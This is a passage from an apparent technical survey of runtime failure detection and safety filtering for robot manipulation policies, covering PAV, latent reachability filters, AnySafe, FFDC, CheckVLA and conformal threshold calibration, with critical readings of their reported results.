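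In one set-up, the VLA π0.5 outputs 50 actions at a time, and PAV divides them into ten blocks of five. A small network predicts the VLA's internal features after each block. A second network uses each prediction to estimate q, the probability that the robot can still complete the task after that block, given that it could before. PAV scores each block by multiplying its q by those of all earlier blocks. If the first four values of q are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.60, the scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.56. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot runs three blocks and then plans again. PAV also adjusts the scores for length, so that longer stretches are not automatically penalized.

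Kim and colleagues train the second network using only whether each recorded run succeeded, without labels for individual blocks. Training raises every q in a successful run and lowers the product of the q values in a failed one. A penalty on the sum of 1 − q over all blocks encourages the network to assign low values to as few blocks as possible. For instance, ten blocks at 0.93 have a product of about 0.5 and a penalty of about 0.7, while nine blocks at 1 and one at 0.5 have the same product but a penalty of 0.5.

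The table shows results on LIBERO, with 50 trials for each task:

| How much of each chunk the robot runs | Success rate | Chunks generated per run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 actions | 87.2% | 38.1 |
| Always 10 actions | 87.5% | 19.2 |
| All 50 actions | 56.8% | 5.4 |
| AutoHorizon, based on the policy's internal attention | 94.5% | 12.7 |
| PAV without a forecast | 84.6% | 22.3 |
| PAV with general image features | 87.0% | 22.2 |
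| PAV | 94.7% | 14.0 |

Kim and colleagues found that adding the forecast raised success by ten points when the training runs and selection rule stayed the same. However, the version without a forecast was a weak baseline, since it did worse than replanning after every five actions. AutoHorizon, which does not forecast outcomes, came within 0.2 points of PAV and needed fewer chunks.

On a real arm, PAV averaged 74.4% over three tasks, compared with 41.1% for the best fixed length. Kim and colleagues did not include AutoHorizon in that test. PAV's calculations took at most 2.5 ms on a graphics card, about 1% of the time the VLA takes to generate a chunk.

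PAV is limited as a safety measure because the robot always runs at least the shortest candidate length, even if the first block scores badly. PAV's training labels also record only task success, not hazards.

### Judging the action or its predicted outcome

Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, generate eight candidate action chunks and use a verifier network to score the first ten actions of each. The robot runs an average of the candidates, weighted toward the higher-scoring ones. The method then trains the policy on the averaged chunks from successful runs, so that the policy later produces better chunks without the verifier.

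Averaging can create a hazard. If one good chunk passes a glass on the left and another on the right, their average goes through the glass. In practice, the weights concentrated on about two of the eight candidates. On LIBERO's long tasks, the robot succeeded in 44.2% of runs with averaging, compared with 34.4% when it ran only the top-scoring candidate. Hiratsuka and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and did not count collisions.

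Two kinds of verifier were also compared, using the same candidates, training labels and number of training steps. One receives the current observation and the candidate actions, while the other receives the latent that a world model predicts will result from those actions.

| Policy and tasks | Policy alone | Verifier judges actions | Verifier judges predicted latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained policy, standard tasks | 54.1% | 76.4% | 71.7% |
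| Longer-trained policy, standard tasks | 83.2% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Longer-trained policy, altered tasks | 20.9% | 25.6% | 27.4% |

For the briefly trained policy, judging the actions directly was clearly better than judging the predicted latents. For the longer-trained policy, the one-point difference on standard tasks could be chance. On LIBERO-plus, which alters the tasks in ways the policy has not trained on, judging the predicted latents was slightly better, mainly because of one of the four task groups.

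The labels favour direct judgment. Hiratsuka and colleagues trained both verifiers to prefer candidates close to the actions recorded in successful runs, and a network that receives the candidate actions can measure that closeness more easily. The labels are also a poor guide to harm. A chunk that strays 2 cm from a recorded path may score well even if it clips a glass, and an unusual but safe route scores badly. The comparison therefore does not settle whether forecasts help detect hazards. The experiments of Shan and colleagues provide more direct evidence on that question.

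The type of latent also seems to matter. In a separate test on LIBERO's long tasks, choosing actions by predicted features from the policy's own network gave 71% success, compared with 45% using those from DINOv2, a general image encoder. Kim and colleagues also got better results with the policy's own features. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy's latent state and planned actions to predict the outcome in words, without generating images. This raised success by an average of 9.3 points across tasks in two simulated benchmarks.

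Generating more candidates does not always help. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the briefly trained policy's success rate from 54.1% to 80.9%. But when Hiratsuka and colleagues generated 64 candidates with their most thoroughly trained policy, success on the altered tasks fell by 5.5%, even though the best candidate was much better. This is probably because a larger set contains more bad candidates that the verifier overrates.

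### Why looking one chunk ahead can be too late

Suppose a chunk ends with the arm 5 cm from an obstacle and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. Nothing has touched the obstacle, so a check that looks for collisions only within the chunk approves it. If the arm can brake at 2 m/s², its stopping distance is

v² / (2b) = 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 m = 6.25 cm

where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. The arm needs 6.25 cm but has only 5 cm, so if braking is its only way out, a collision is already unavoidable. The next check will predict the collision correctly, but even with full braking the arm will hit the obstacle at about 0.22 m/s.

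Generating more chunks at that point does not help, because the collision happens whichever chunk the robot executes. The system needed to reject the earlier chunk because it led to this state. Shan and colleagues found related cases in their simulations in which an accepted chunk caused an accident after the period the check covered.

A longer forecast helps only partly, because it is less accurate and still assumes one particular sequence of actions. A safety check needs to determine whether any sequence of actions could still prevent the accident. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, does this, but it has traditionally required exact equations of motion and a handwritten description of the failure.

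### The safety Bellman equation

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this method to the latents of a world model. Its latent safety filter can therefore handle failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling from a bag. Building the filter takes three stages.

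First, they train a world model on recordings of the robot. Next, people label recorded images as safe or failed, and a network learns a failure margin ℓ(z), a number that should be positive if the scene with latent z is safe and negative if the failure has already happened. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates a value V(z), which satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

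V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a in 𝒜 of E[V(z′)] }

Here z is the current latent, a is an action from the set 𝒜 of available actions, and z′ is the next latent the world model predicts after that action. E averages over the model's possible predictions and is unnecessary if the model gives only one. The maximum selects the action with the best future, and the minimum scores that future by its worst moment. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), a negative V means the system will fail no matter which actions it takes.

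For the braking arm, ℓ can be the distance to the obstacle, which is 5 cm. V is the smallest distance reached under the best possible braking, or 5 − 6.25 = −1.25 cm. Because V is negative, the current state is unsafe even though ℓ is positive.

The same calculation works with a learned margin. Suppose a robot has just jerked the closed end of an open bag of sweets upwards. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) = 0.8. The next state has a value of −0.6 if the robot continues and −0.2 if it slows down. Using the better option, V(z) = min(0.8, −0.2) = −0.2. This is negative, so some sweets will spill whatever the robot does.

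Nakamura and colleagues use a slightly modified equation in training:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over a in 𝒜 of E[V(z′)] }

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives the present slightly more weight and ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. The same training produces the safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest future value. This training needs no demonstrations of how to recover.

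At run time, the filter predicts the next state, z′, for each action from the task policy. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over for that step. A one-step forecast is enough because V summarises what can happen later. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and ran the filter 15 times a second.

### Keeping sweets in an open bag

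The researchers recorded 1,300 short runs with an open bag of Skittles to build the filter for the real arm. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag safely in 150 and spilled Skittles in the other 150. They then tested the filter with a strong task policy, which had learned to lift the bag by the middle, and a weak one. The weak policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which a hidden seal kept the Skittles inside.

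The filter reduced the number of runs in which the weak policy spilled sweets from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15. Without the filter, the policy often lost about 85% of the bag's contents. With it, three of the four spills involved a single sweet, and the worst lost 24% of the contents. The strong policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not visibly worsen a policy that was already safe. These counts exclude runs in which the robot failed to grasp the bag.

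The filter also works with a human operator. When a person using a remote control tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the safety policy took over and kept the sweets inside. It slowed the operator's side-to-side movements without stopping them, and it did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so an ordinary collision check would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the value V provided an early warning by becoming negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The margin ℓ became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task safely in the rest.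 With another method, which estimated the probability of failure, a block toppled in 22% of runs at the stricter setting, and the robot never lifted the green block in another 70%.

The filter did less well with unfamiliar objects. It still prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth on it. But it failed to prevent them with at least two of three varieties of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer and have different weights. With one variety, the safety policy took over before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image features transferred to the new bags but the predictions of how the bags would move did not.

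Switching controllers at the last moment can also disrupt the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura et al., 2025) describes a filter that instead adjusts the task policy's action smoothly. It doubled the task completion rate compared with earlier switching filters.

### Using an image to say what to avoid

A basic latent safety filter covers only the failure in its training labels. To make the robot avoid something else, an engineer has to train a new margin and a new value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this step by letting the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets in one corner of a table.

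AnySafe encodes the picture as a latent c and replaces the fixed margin with

ℓ(z; c) = −sim(p(z), p(c))

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, and p is a small network that extracts the features relevant to the failure. The more closely the scene resembles the picture, the lower the margin. A scene counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ, which Agrawal and colleagues set from labelled pairs of images. During training, they use randomly chosen recorded images as the outcome to avoid, so that one value function V(z; c) covers many constraints.

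AnySafe's warnings depend on the network p for their accuracy. In a simulated driving task, they had a balanced accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle. Without p, balanced accuracy fell to 75.5%, because similarity between the world model's raw features does not match human judgments of similarity.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested AnySafe on a real arm with a brush. An operator could sweep chocolates freely around a table until the chocolates approached the forbidden region shown in the picture, when the filter intervened. In 30 replayed runs that headed for forbidden regions, it kept the objects at the required distance with violations below 2%. AnySafe also recognised a new forbidden region from a picture, while three fixed filters, each trained for one region, all missed it, even though it lay between two of the regions they were trained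 for.

AnySafe still needs pictures similar to those in its training data, so a picture of a broken glass would be of little use to a model trained only on chocolates. AnySafe also needs detailed labels to train p, which in the sweeping task came from the positions of the objects in the images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to constraints expressed in language.

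### What a guarantee means with learned models

The filter provably prevents failure if the dynamics, the margin and the solution of the undiscounted Bellman equation are all exact. If V(z) is at least 0, the current state is not a failure, and at least one action leads to a next state whose value is also at least 0. The same argument applies to that state and to every later one, so a robot that starts in a safe state and always hands over control in time never fails.

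Each part of the argument can fail when the models are learned. The world model may predict that the bag stays upright when it will tip, the margin may not account for a sweet hidden behind the gripper, and the estimate of V may be too high because reinforcement learning has not found the true solution. Nakamura and colleagues say that, for these reasons, their implementation has no formal assurance. Even an exact V would protect the robot only in situations that its models represent correctly.

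Part of the problem can be measured in a simulated driving task where the exact answer is known. From 250 starting positions in which a perfect controller can always avoid the obstacle, a safety policy trained on the car's true state succeeded 246 times, and a version that used camera images and a world model succeeded 240 times. The first policy had the true dynamics and the true margin, so its four failures came from imperfect training alone. Having to learn the dynamics and the margin as well led to six more failures.

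A threshold above zero allows for some error. If the estimated value of the next state is never more than 0.3 too high, an estimate above 0.3 means the true value is positive. But this helps only if the error has a known limit, and nobody has established one for the bag. Uncertainty-aware versions of the filter are also designed to keep the robot away from states unlike the training data, where the error is likely to be largest.

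AnySafe includes a narrow statistical guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues choose δ so that the similarity test recognises at least a chosen share of failures, 90% in the main sweeping experiment. This holds on average for images drawn in the same way as those used to set δ, and it covers only the margin ℓ. The filter applies the same threshold to V, assuming that V has little error of its own, so the robot is not guaranteed to avoid the forbidden region in 90% of its runs.

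## Comparing prediction with observation during execution

Once the arm is moving, the system can compare each new camera image with the predicted scene, but the size of a visual difference is a poor guide to its importance. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels, each covering 2 mm of the table, a shadow that darkens a fifth of the picture by 20% of the brightness range changes the average pixel by 4%. If the gripper closes 4 mm to one side of a mug's handle, only about 120 pixels along two edges change, so the average changes by less than 0.2% even at full contrast. The harmless shadow therefore scores more than twenty times higher than the gripper error, which may ruin the grasp. The Chamfer distance in the Gaussian-splatting check has a similar weakness in 3D.

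The forecast adds its own errors, since a video model may blur the gripper or invent a reflection. The failure detector in *RAFAIL* (2026) therefore checks relationships between the things that matter for the task instead of the whole scene. On three real tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best competing method.

### One new image against a stored forecast

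The verifier in *When to Trust Imagination*, called FFDC, learns which differences matter. It works with a WAM that outputs up to 64 actions at a time, along with latents for the frames that should follow. The system stores both. During the movement, FFDC combines five inputs:

- features of the instruction
- the stored frames for the last few moments
- one new camera image
- the stored frames for the next few moments
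- the actions due in that time

An attention network combines the inputs into a confidence score between 0 and 1. It restricts which inputs can draw on one another, so a predicted frame draws only on earlier actions. If the score is at least 0.5, the robot continues with the stored actions. Otherwise it discards them and the WAM plans again from the new image. Only the camera image is new at each check, so the system reuses its earlier calculations for everything else, and a check takes 0.015 seconds.

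FFDC learns from action segments that work and segments that fail. The working segments come from demonstrations and a few successful runs. Some of the failing segments come from a few failed runs, and software creates the rest by corrupting good demonstrations. It swaps pairs of actions, reverses the gripper command, adds random noise to the second half of the segment, or shrinks the movements towards the end.

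These artificial failures are easy to produce, but they put wrong commands into a scene where nothing has gone wrong. After a slip, the scene has changed while the commands are still the ones the policy intended, and only the few failed runs can contain examples of that. Shan and colleagues, by contrast, executed their altered chunks in a simulator and labelled what happened. *When to Trust Imagination* acknowledges that its examples may not cover the full range of real deviations.

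### How much the learned comparison adds

The main test used 50 simulated two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, with 100 runs per task in a standard setting and 100 in randomised scenes. The planning calls and times in the table are for the randomised setting.

| Method | Success, standard | Success, randomised | Planning calls per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WAM, 16 actions at a time | 87.7% | 85.7% | 5.47 | 24.5 s |
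| Retrained WAM, 16 actions at a time | 84.6% | 83.8% | 4.76 | 22.0 s |
| Retrained WAM, 64 actions at a time | 87.5% | 87.4% | 1.68 | 13.7 s |
| Pixel similarity check | 86.7% | 85.1% | 2.03 | 31.0 s |
| Latent similarity check | 85.8% | 85.4% | 1.77 | 16.6 s |
| FFDC | 88.9% | 88.2% | 1.69 | 16.2 s |

Compared with the original WAM, FFDC raised success in randomised scenes from 85.7% to 88.2% and cut planning calls by 69%. But most of this improvement came from retraining the WAM to produce longer chunks. The retrained model reached 87.4% without the check, using almost the same number of calls. FFDC added 0.8 points in randomised scenes and 1.4 points in standard ones. With 5,000 runs in each setting, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.3 points, so the benefit of the check in these simulations is small and somewhat uncertain.

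The two simpler checks measure the cosine similarity between the predicted and observed scenes, one in pixels and the other in latents, and replan when it is too low. Both appear to use the retrained WAM, and both did worse than running 64 actions with no check, by about two points in randomised scenes. Unnecessary replanning may have hurt them, since the retrained WAM was also less successful when it replanned every 16 actions. The pixel check was also slow, at 1.16 seconds per check, because the system first had to turn the predicted latents into images. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* also found that raw distance to a predicted frame worked less well as an alarm than a learned comparison.

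FFDC helped most on tasks that needed precision. In one run of a task to hang a mug on a rack, the robot executed a full chunk of 64 actions, FFDC interrupted the next chunk after 32 actions, and the robot replanned and finished in six more. In randomised scenes, the success rate on this task was 44% with FFDC and 33% with fixed chunks of 64 actions.

*When to Trust Imagination* also reports success rates on the five hardest tasks with one of FFDC's inputs removed at a time. Success fell from 76.4% to 71.6% without the stored frames, 72.4% without the new camera image, 73.4% without the actions and 74.8% without the instruction. Each version ran only 500 times, so any one of these drops could be due to chance. Still, none of the reduced versions clearly beat the 74.0% that the robot achieved with no check, which suggests that the comparison needs all of its inputs.

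The results on a real two-armed robot were better. Over six tasks, such as pouring from a bowl and clearing a table, the robot succeeded in 75.0% of runs with FFDC, 61.7% with fixed chunks of 64 actions, and 65.8% with the original WAM and chunks of 16. FFDC took 41 seconds per run, about two seconds more than the fixed 64-action chunks and less than half as long as the 16-action chunks. The success rate for each task is a multiple of 5%, so there were probably 20 runs per task, or 120 per method. The 13-point gain over fixed 64-action chunks is slightly larger than chance would easily explain. A check plausibly matters more on a real robot because its motors and grip are less predictable than a simulator's.

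*When to Trust Imagination* also compared FFDC's decisions with the outcomes of about 2,000 simulated runs. The AUROC was 0.786. Without a check, the robot failed in 77.8% of the cases where FFDC would have replanned and in 31.6% of those where FFDC would have continued.

### Other things to compare

Some systems make harmless differences smaller before they score them. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, compare changes in the scene instead of the scene itself. A small network predicts how the latent should change over the next few steps, given the current latent and action. The divergence is

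E = 1 − cos(Δẑ, Δz)

where Δẑ is the predicted change, Δz is the observed one and cos is their cosine similarity. Subtracting one latent from another removes whatever stayed the same, such as the tabletop. A shadow that falls across the table in those few steps still counts as a change, so the system also ignores isolated peaks and interrupts the chunk only if E stays high for several steps in a row. This score has a weakness when the scene is almost still. Both changes are then close to zero, and the angle between them is mostly noise.

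VLA-Corrector raised the success rate on RoboTwin from 65.4% to 73.1% for a VLA that executed actions in chunks of 50, with 5,000 runs per method. Shortening the chunks to 30 actions took about the same time per step as adding the monitor and gave 69.4%. VLA-Corrector's gain over this fairer baseline was 3.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the replanning step, which uses the measured divergence to steer the new actions.

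*PATCH* (2026) compares prediction with observation in only part of the image. It uses the planned actions to work out which region the robot will cross or affect, and it raises an alarm only for a lasting change there that the robot's own movement does not explain. This addresses dilution because a shadow at the far end of the table lies outside the region, while a mug in the arm's path fills much of it. However, the method does not detect an object toppling outside the region.

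Some errors, such as a gripper pressing too hard on a plate, do not appear in images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a system called FAWAM that predicts the forces and torques at the end of the arm, so an unexpected contact shows up as a difference from the prediction.

Another problem is that a scene can have several normal outcomes. If a cloth can fold to the left or the right, a forecast of one fold will differ greatly from the other, even though both are equally good. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) instead scores an observation by how unusual it is under a learned world model. The model learns from successful demonstrations to turn random noise into the latent that should follow a given history and set of actions. To score an observation, the system runs this process backwards and measures how unusual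 the resulting noise is. Either fold should then count as normal if the demonstrations included both.

### A fresh forecast from every image

FFDC needs a policy that predicts the future, which an ordinary VLA does not. Liu and colleagues therefore give CheckVLA a separately trained world model, which stays frozen while the robot works. They tested it in simulated kitchens, on a mobile robot that receives ten commands per second in chunks of 50, so a chunk lasts five seconds. With each new image, CheckVLA does the following:

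1. An image encoder, also frozen, turns the image into a latent.
2. The system measures the distance d between this latent and the one that the world model forecast for this moment.
3. It converts d into a standard score.
4. A risk network takes the last 32 scores, a little over three seconds' worth, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1.
5. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the policy plans again. If not, the world model starts a new forecast of up to eight steps from the latest image and the remaining commands.

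The third step is necessary because forecasts further ahead are less accurate. The standard score is

d̃ = (d − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

where ℓ is the span, the number of steps between the forecast and the moment it describes, and μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of d for that span in successful runs. Suppose forecasts one step ahead usually miss by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and forecasts eight steps ahead miss by 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A distance of 0.10 then gives a score of 3 after one step, which is suspicious, but only 0.25 after eight steps. In normal operation the span is a single step. Longer spans occur when an image goes missing or a calculation runs late.

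Restarting the forecast at every image stops errors from accumulating, but it also discards the original prediction. If the arm knocks over a mug, the next forecast starts from an image of the fallen mug and correctly predicts that it will stay down. The divergence rises for a moment and then returns to normal, so CheckVLA relies on its risk network's three-second window to retain evidence of the fall. FFDC's stored frames still show an upright mug until the chunk ends, although they become less reliable over time.

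### Changing the remaining actions

After an alarm, CheckVLA does not stop the robot. The policy needs about 0.3 seconds to plan, and the arm executes three more of the old commands in that time. The system forces the new chunk to begin with those three commands, so that the arm does not jerk when it switches. From then on it blends the old plan into the new one as the policy generates it. The weight of the old plan is

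W = exp(−1.38 e) · exp(−λ (h − 3))

where e is how far the standardised risk exceeds the threshold, h is the number of steps since the alarm, and λ is 0.6 for the wheels and 0.9 for the arm. At the first new step, an alarm that barely crosses the threshold, with e = 0.1, gives the old plan a weight of 0.87. With e = 1 the weight is 0.25, so a large divergence permits a large correction.

Liu and colleagues compared ways of replanning from 1,080 saved moments when an alarm had gone off. A single blended rewrite rescued 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, but caused 2.8% of those that would have succeeded to fail. A new plan without blending rescued 13.2% and caused 6.8% to fail. Waiting for the end of the chunk rescued only 7.4%.

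*ReEnvision* (2026) argues that existing methods, including FFDC, do not identify which remaining actions a changed future affects, so they may alter good actions or leave bad ones unchanged. This criticism seems to apply to CheckVLA too, because its weights depend on the size of the alarm and the position in the chunk, but not on what went wrong. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) avoids replanning in the middle of a chunk. It prepares several chunks with a forecast for each, and at every step it runs the action from the chunk whose predicted latent is closest to the observed one, even if none of the forecasts is close.

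### Testing CheckVLA

On 50 kitchen tasks, CheckVLA succeeded in 36.1% of runs. The fairest comparison is with a robot that replans at fixed intervals and calls the policy equally often, about ten times per run. That robot succeeded in 27.6%. Of the 8.5-point gain, 3.9 points came from using the check to decide when to replan, 2.6 from adjusting the blend to the size of the alarm, and 2.0 from a memory of earlier images.

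Liu and colleagues report that CheckVLA rewrote actions in only 4.8% of the 1,500 runs on these tasks, which does not fit these results. Rewrites in 4.8% of runs could raise success by at most 4.8 points, but adding the check and its rewrites to a robot that never replanned within a chunk raised success by 11 points, from 23.1% to 34.1%. CheckVLA also made more than two extra calls to the policy per run, which implies far more rewrites. They report the same 4.8% as the false alarm rate for successful runs, so the table may list the wrong quantity.

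In a separate set of 606 undisturbed runs, CheckVLA rewrote actions in 34.8% of runs. Its success rate was 68.9%, compared with 64.8% for replanning at fixed intervals and 61.4% for no replanning within a chunk. The lead over fixed-interval replanning is small enough that it could be due to chance.

To test the alarm, Liu and colleagues disturbed 1,080 runs by pushing the robot or an object, shifting a joint, or moving something the robot needed. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the disturbance but early enough for the new actions to take effect while at least one of the tested repairs could still save the task. They set every detector to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful runs.

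| Detector | Failures caught in time | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| World model trained with shuffled commands | 37.9% | 31.0% |
| World model that receives no commands | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| One forecast for the whole chunk | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| Latest divergence only, no three-second window | 66.1% | 41.2% |
| Classifier on the policy's features, once per chunk | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| CheckVLA | 77.9% | 47.6% |

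Access to the robot's commands made the greatest difference, which supports the argument that an alarm needs a reference to compare the current movement against. Restarting the forecast was also clearly worthwhile, even though it discards the original prediction. The classifier did surprisingly well considering it runs only when the policy plans a new chunk of actions. Many of these failures evidently took seconds to become irreversible, so the test is weighted toward slow failures rather than sudden ones.

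The world model did not always use the commands correctly. In the test with altered action chunks described earlier, it matched commands to outcomes in 79.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was lowest, at 74.8%, when the gripper command was reversed. This matters because a robot can drop an object if it opens the gripper at the wrong moment.

Liu and colleagues also measured the response to harmless changes, with 360 runs for each kind. CheckVLA intervened unnecessarily in 6.1% of runs with a slightly shaking camera, 7.4% with a brief partial obstruction of the view and 5.6% with a changed background, compared with 4.8% in normal conditions. This tolerance came from training, since unnecessary interventions across all the harmless changes rose from 6.5% to 14.8% when the researchers left harmless deviations out of the risk network's training examples. A learned comparison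 can thus be trained to ignore a visual difference, but the tested changes did not include moving shadows or new lighting.

CheckVLA caught fewer failures in time when the disturbances were unfamiliar. When Liu and colleagues left one family of disturbances out of both networks' training, CheckVLA caught 69% to 71% of the failures those disturbances caused, down from 76% to 80%.

### When agreement goes with success

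All these checks assume that a run is going well while the scene follows the forecast. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, tested this assumption on two WAMs, Cosmos-Policy in simulated kitchens and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin. They scored the agreement at each point as

c = exp(−0.1 d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the predicted latent and the real one. They then averaged the scores over each run and compared runs of the same task.

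Successful runs generally had higher agreement. The agreement score alone separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. However, Ruan and colleagues calculated these figures only for tasks in which successful runs had the higher average agreement, which makes the score look better than it is. Across all tasks, they report that the average scores for successes and failures differed by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. If both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.76. The score also covers the whole run, including the part after a failure, so it does not measure how early an alarm would come.

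In some tasks, such as turning on a tap, the relationship was reversed, with failed runs agreeing better with the prediction than successful ones. Ruan and colleagues found that in many of these failed runs the robot had stopped doing anything useful and the WAM correctly predicted an almost motionless scene, which they call background collapse. More generally, agreement was lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.35 for the two models. A raw agreement score therefore favours a robot that stands still over one that is doing something difficult.

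A stalled arm is usually safe, so this weakness matters more for finishing tasks than for preventing accidents. But it can also hide damage that has already happened, because broken glass lying on the floor is as easy to predict as an empty table. CheckVLA's standard scores correct for how far ahead a forecast is, but not for how much motion there is in the scene.

Measuring progress on the task would reveal when the robot has stalled. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a system, TempoWAM, that estimates how far the next few actions would advance the task. If the rate of progress is too low, the robot discards the remaining actions in the current chunk and replans. Like other measures of progress, this estimate does not detect harm to other objects.

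Agreement between prediction and observation provides information that the policy's confidence does not. Liu and colleagues sorted undisturbed runs by the policy's uncertainty during planning and by CheckVLA's risk score. When the policy was confident, 12% of runs with a low risk score failed, compared with 48% of those with a high score. Runs with a confident policy and a high risk score made up a quarter of all runs but almost half of all failures.

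Ruan and colleagues also tried using agreement among forecasts to choose actions in advance. The WAM generated eight candidate chunks with a forecast for each, and the robot ran the one whose forecast was closest to the average of all eight. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% for Cosmos-Policy and from 90.2% to 93.0% for LingBot-VA. Both gains could be due to chance. The method measures only whether the forecasts agree, so it cannot catch a mistake they all share.

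### The effect on accidents

None of these experiments counts collisions, drops or injuries. *When to Trust Imagination* reports success, time and planning calls. Liu and colleagues report a harm rate, but they define harm as a rewrite turning a successful run into a failed one.

Better task success may well go with fewer accidents, but replanning mid-movement sends the arm along a path that no one has checked for obstacles. The long chunks that make FFDC fast also make the robot rely on the verifier for longer.

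Speed is another limit. In an example that Liu and colleagues use to explain CheckVLA, an object slips at step 15, the alarm comes at step 20 and new actions begin at step 23, 0.8 seconds after the slip. A mug that falls 30 cm hits the table in 0.25 seconds. FFDC's check is much quicker, but replanning after an alarm may take about 1.9 seconds, because a rival method that requires a fresh WAM forecast for each check took that long.

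Liu and colleagues had annotators assign a main cause to 140 of the failures that remained with CheckVLA. In 31%, the alarm came too late or not at all, and in another 24%, the situation was physically unrecoverable before the new actions took effect. The world model's errors about hidden objects or contacts accounted for 19%, and policy mistakes that no alarm could fix accounted for 14%. All of this evidence comes from simulation. Simulators can record contacts and falls, as Shan and colleagues' experiments show, so researchers could also count hazards in runs they now score only for success.

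## Setting the alarm threshold

A check produces a number, such as a risk score or a distance between two scenes, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Pan and colleagues picked the threshold with the highest task success, and FFDC uses 0.5. Users can't tell from either choice how often the check will be wrong. Many failure detectors therefore use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from recorded runs and limits how often the check interrupts a run that is going well.

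### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration runs separate from the runs used to train the model. To get a false alarm rate of at most α, an engineer takes four steps:

1. Record n successful runs that the model has not trained on.
2. Note the highest score that the check gives in each run.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest.
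4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest number. The robot raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a short proof. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of falling in one of the first 95 places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. It holds even if the world model is inaccurate, and it holds for any distribution of scores.

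The number of calibration runs, n, limits how strict α can be. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives an infinite threshold and the check never raises an alarm. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, a 1% limit needs 99, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses 19 runs for its 5% limit, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 numbers.

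The "+ 1" in the formula also matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs and α = 0.05, the correct threshold is the 20th smallest number. Without the "+ 1", it would be the 19th, and the false alarm rate could reach 2/21, or about 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1", so it describes its false alarm level as approximate.

Even the correct formula limits only the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets an engineer might have recorded. A particular set may contain unusually smooth runs, which make the threshold too low. With 19 runs and a 5% limit, the real false alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 99 runs, that chance falls to about 2.5%.

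### Calibrating on whole runs

The second step uses the highest score in a run because a robot checks its scores many times during the run. If an engineer calibrated on individual chunks instead, even a low false alarm rate per chunk could add up to a high rate per run. Errors in neighbouring chunks also tend to be correlated, so chunks from one run are not exchangeable.

Calibrating on the highest score in each run solves both problems, because a run raises an alarm if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this argument to limit the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates on the highest scores and sets its threshold at their 90% quantile.

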